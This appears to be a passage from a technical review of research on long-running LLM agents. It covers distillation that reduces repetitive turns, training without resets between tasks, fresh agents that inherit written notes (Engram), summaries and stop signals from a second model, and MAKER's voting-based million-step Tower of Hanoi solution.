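Reinforcement learning is expensive, so developers often train a small agent to copy the runs of a large one. Cao and colleagues, whose 1.7-billion-parameter agent kept rewording a failed web search, tested whether a small agent trained this way also learns to keep making progress. They collected 3,000 runs by GPT-4.1 on maths problems and 3,000 on questions that require web searches. They kept only the successful runs and trained eight small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to predict each token GPT-4.1 had written.

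They then measured how closely each turn resembled an earlier one. Their main score is

S(i) = max(j < i) ROUGE-L( turn i, turn j )

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no words in common. Taking the maximum over all earlier turns catches an agent that alternates between two failed ideas. A second score compared meanings instead of words, and a third was a language model's rating of how far each turn repeated failed work. The correlations between the three scores were above 0.92.

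All the students repeated themselves more than the teacher did. The gap was wider for smaller models and for later turns, and in the worst cases the word-overlap score came close to 0.9. The students were just as repetitive on questions from their own training set, so unfamiliar questions weren't the reason.

The increase over a run partly results from how the score is calculated. Turn 8 can resemble any of seven earlier turns, while turn 2 has only one, so the maximum similarity tends to rise even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Comparing students with the teacher removes some of this effect, but a strong teacher finishes easy questions early, so its late turns come from a different set of questions than a student's. The runs were also short, with a limit of 10 turns and an average of about four. The agents used greedy decoding, which makes repetition more likely.

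Copying alone, then, improved the students' answers without passing on the teacher's ability to change course. To correct this, Progress-Aware Distillation has each student attempt the training questions itself and compares its run with the teacher's. It adds this loss to the ordinary next-token loss:

L = −log σ( β [ ℓ(teacher's run) − ℓ(student's run) ] − f )

ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to a run, and σ and β work as in *DeLoop*'s loss. The loss falls as the student comes to find the teacher's run more likely than its own. The margin *f* decides how hard the training pushes:

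f = c · ( α · max(0, ΔS) + (1 − α) · w )

ΔS is the student's average repetition score minus the teacher's, and w is 1 if the student's answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. If *c* and α are both 0.5, a student that answers wrongly and scores 0.7 for repetition, when the teacher scores 0.3, gets a margin of 0.35. A student that answers correctly and is no more repetitive than the teacher gets a margin of zero.

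The table shows accuracy averaged over the maths and web-search questions. GPT-4.1 scored 80.7%.

| Student | Before training | After copying | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.8% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.6% | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 61.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.6% | 56.4% | 61.0% |

The penalty also made runs shorter. Across all eight students and all test sets, the average run length fell from 4.1 turns to 3.7, and token use fell by 21%. A second round of the same training further improved Llama-3.2-3B on maths. Its repetition score fell from 0.68 after copying to 0.57 after one round and 0.35 after two, while its accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.6% and then 61.2%. Further rounds changed little.

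Another of Cao and colleagues' tests suggests that the repetition score accounts for only part of the gain of about five points in accuracy. With α at zero, the margin ignores repetition and depends only on whether the answer was right. For the three models they tested this way, this version still scored 2.2 to 4.4 points higher than copying, and including repetition added another 1.0 to 1.6. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the student compare its own runs with better ones. This is a version of an old remedy for the problems of imitation learning, which is to train the learner on situations it gets itself into.

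Simpler measures against repetition did not improve Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the web-search questions. Making recently used tokens less likely during generation lowered it from 66.6% to 66.2% at the mildest setting and to 61.6% at the strongest. Training the model to copy shorter versions of the teacher's runs gave 66.4%. The full method reached 70.8%.

Removing most loops hardly helped Qwen3-8B in *DeLoop*, and the results may differ because the two studies replaced the repeated action differently. *DeLoop* took the preferred action from the agent's own run, which had usually failed, while this study took it from a stronger agent's run that had found the answer. If a small agent repeats itself because it doesn't know the useful step, it needs an example of that step more than a penalty for repeating.

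The main drawback is computing time. For Qwen3-4B on the web-search questions, copying took 35 minutes on one processor. Generating the student's own runs took another 74 minutes and the extra training 22, so the whole process took nearly four times as long as copying alone. The method also needs a stronger agent to copy, which the developer of the best model doesn't have.

### Training without a fresh start for each task

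Training and testing usually reset everything between tasks, while an agent at work may carry its history and files from one task to the next. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes *No Reset*, a study by Froger and colleagues. The researchers built sequences of tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants, and SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents. Agents became less reliable when their history, memory, files and earlier errors carried over. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on whole sequences, so that training took into account how early actions affected later tasks. According to Voss, this made agents more reliable and also helped on kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Voss gives no success rates, so the size of the gain is unclear.

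A similar change has helped robots, which have to deal with the scene their last task left behind rather than a stalled conversation. *CRONOS* (2026) trained robot-control models either with or without resetting the scene after each task, then had them perform four tasks in a row. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, training without resets raised one model's success rate from 26% to 40% and another's from 18% to 33%, and the relative advantage was greater by the fourth.

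Carrying work over from one task to the next can help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five agents on series of research tasks, with and without a reset between tasks. All five found useful solutions sooner on average when they kept their earlier work. The effect on their final results varied by agent and by type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained enough to nearly catch up with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

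Whether a reset helps seems to depend on what it erases. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gave agents long series of data-analysis requests and, in one experiment, reset the working environment once partway through. Accuracy on later requests improved in tasks where agents had been doing badly and fell in tasks where they had been doing well. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, because unusually good or bad results tend to be followed by more typical ones. But a reset would plausibly help an agent that had been relying on a faulty table and hurt one that had been relying on a correct table.

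In the same benchmark, agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early on, apparently because they reused tables and variables they had already built. This saves time when the earlier work is right, but fewer checks give agents fewer chances to notice mistakes in it, so those mistakes can persist.

### Fresh agents with written notes

A harness can keep the good work and discard the rest by starting a new agent with an empty context and a written account of what the last one learned. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh et al., 2026) describes one such system, Engram. Each agent forms a hypothesis, writes code, tests it in a simulator and studies the result. When it decides it is finished, it saves all its code and logs in an archive and adds a short summary to a shared digest, covering what it tried, what it learned,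 what failed and what to do next. The next agent starts from the digest and can look things up in the archive.

In Karimi and colleagues' main test, each system had to find a cheap way to copy data between cloud computing centres around the world. They ran each system ten times, with up to 100 simulations per run, and averaged the cost of the best solutions. The best method by human experts costs $626.

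| System | Average cost of its best solution |
|---|---|
| One agent in one long context | $902 |
| One agent whose older context is summarised | $765 |
| A series of fresh agents that inherit only the best code | $700 |
| Engram: fresh agents with the digest and archive | $662 |

The fresh contexts account for most of the improvement. Passing on only the code saved $202 compared with the single agent, and adding the digest and archive saved another $38. This fits the view that a long context full of old attempts holds agents back, and it suggests that the work itself can be a good record. A working program contains most of what the next agent needs to continue, whereas an agent halfway through counting servers would leave nothing as useful.

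The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, though. The single agent ran fewer useful experiments before it stopped making progress, so the series of agents also benefited from more attempts. A new agent may also try different ideas. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the single agent the same number of experiments and the same encouragement to start again.

The digest seems most valuable when a new approach does worse at first than the one it replaces. In one series, an early agent found a solution that cost $772. Its successor reformulated the problem as a mathematical optimisation, and the cost rose to $1,104. The next attempt failed too. The agent after that used the record of these failures to work out what was missing and brought the cost down to $644. An agent that inherited only the best code would have received the $772 version, with no sign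 that anyone had tried the better approach.

Engram's advantage was much smaller on an easier problem, reordering database tables so that a model could reuse earlier computation. It scored 0.721, compared with 0.719 for an earlier system whose separate agents don't share notes. The approach also depends on an evaluator that can score any solution at any time, which many agent tasks don't have. A digest of mistaken conclusions could also mislead every later agent.

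Notes have to cover what remains to be done as well as what is finished. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) describes a harness that stores the two separately for computer-use agents. On 40 tasks, hiding the record of goals, limits and unmet requirements cut the share of tasks completed from 22.5% to 17.5%, and the average partial score from 55.9% to 44.0%. The agents could still see their finished work and made about as many calls as before. We would expect this from agents that keep working without knowing what is missing, although the drop in completed tasks is only two tasks.

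### Summaries and stop signals from a second model

A harness can also hand part of the job to another model. When Lu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B see only its latest steps, it completed 28.4% of their tasks. Adding its own summaries of the earlier steps, updated every five steps, raised this to 34.9%, and summaries by the diffusion model LLaDA-8B raised it to 40.5%. With its full history, it completed 45.0%. Lost records were therefore costing this agent a lot, and a model that performs badly as an agent can still keep good notes. (In the navigation puzzles, the summaries made things worse.)

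They also had a second model check every five steps whether the agent was stuck and, if so, end the run. As the second model, autoregressive models stopped runs readily, which removed many redundant steps but also cut off many runs that were still making progress. Diffusion models stopped fewer runs and did less damage. A stop signal like this reduces the money spent on stalled runs, but it does less to address why they stall.

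### A million steps, one at a time

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, which gives each model call a single step, whereas Engram gives each agent a large piece of work. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in the earlier dispute about this puzzle began to fail at seven or eight disks.

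Each call to the model includes the rule for choosing a move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The call leaves out the thousands of earlier moves, so the model can't imitate mistakes in them or lose its place among them. The software requests each step several times and accepts the first answer that leads every other by *k* votes. It also throws out answers that are badly formatted or unusually long, since these are more likely to be wrong.

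The arithmetic shows why voting works so well here. Suppose each vote is right with probability *p*, all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, and the votes are independent. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / ( 1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k )

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct step by p/(1 − p), which is 99 if *p* is 99%. For a puzzle of this length, that gives:

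| Required lead | Average calls per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1.0 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 2.0 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Voting uses about four times as many calls and makes success almost certain on a task that would otherwise be hopeless. The constant-error formula from LeCun's argument still applies, but voting lowers the error rate enough to make a million steps feasible. The method still needs more than four million calls to solve a puzzle that an ordinary program can solve in a fraction of a second.

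MAKER's success is strong evidence that errors in carrying out known steps needn't limit the length of a task. It doesn't show which source of error mattered most, because the design removes both the model's past mistakes and its long context, and adds voting. It also doesn't test whether a model can work out what to do, since the prompt for every call includes the method.

Few tasks divide as neatly, because someone has to know the procedure in advance and the current state has to be small enough to hand over exactly. The votes also need to be comparable, which is easy when a step has one right answer and hard when many different paragraphs would be acceptable. The running sum and the MD5 calculation meet these conditions. In the MD5 experiment, seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, and software that handed out one round at a time would have prevented that. Voting wouldn't help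 if most copies of the model misread a rule in the same way, because they would agree on the wrong answer.

Repairing software or researching a question usually meets none of these conditions at the start, though parts of the job may. An agent could find a fault by exploring, then use separate calls to make a repetitive change in 300 files, with a test for each file. But many of the stalls occur during the exploring. In the invoice example, nobody could have listed "open the PDF template" as a step without first finding out that the template existed.
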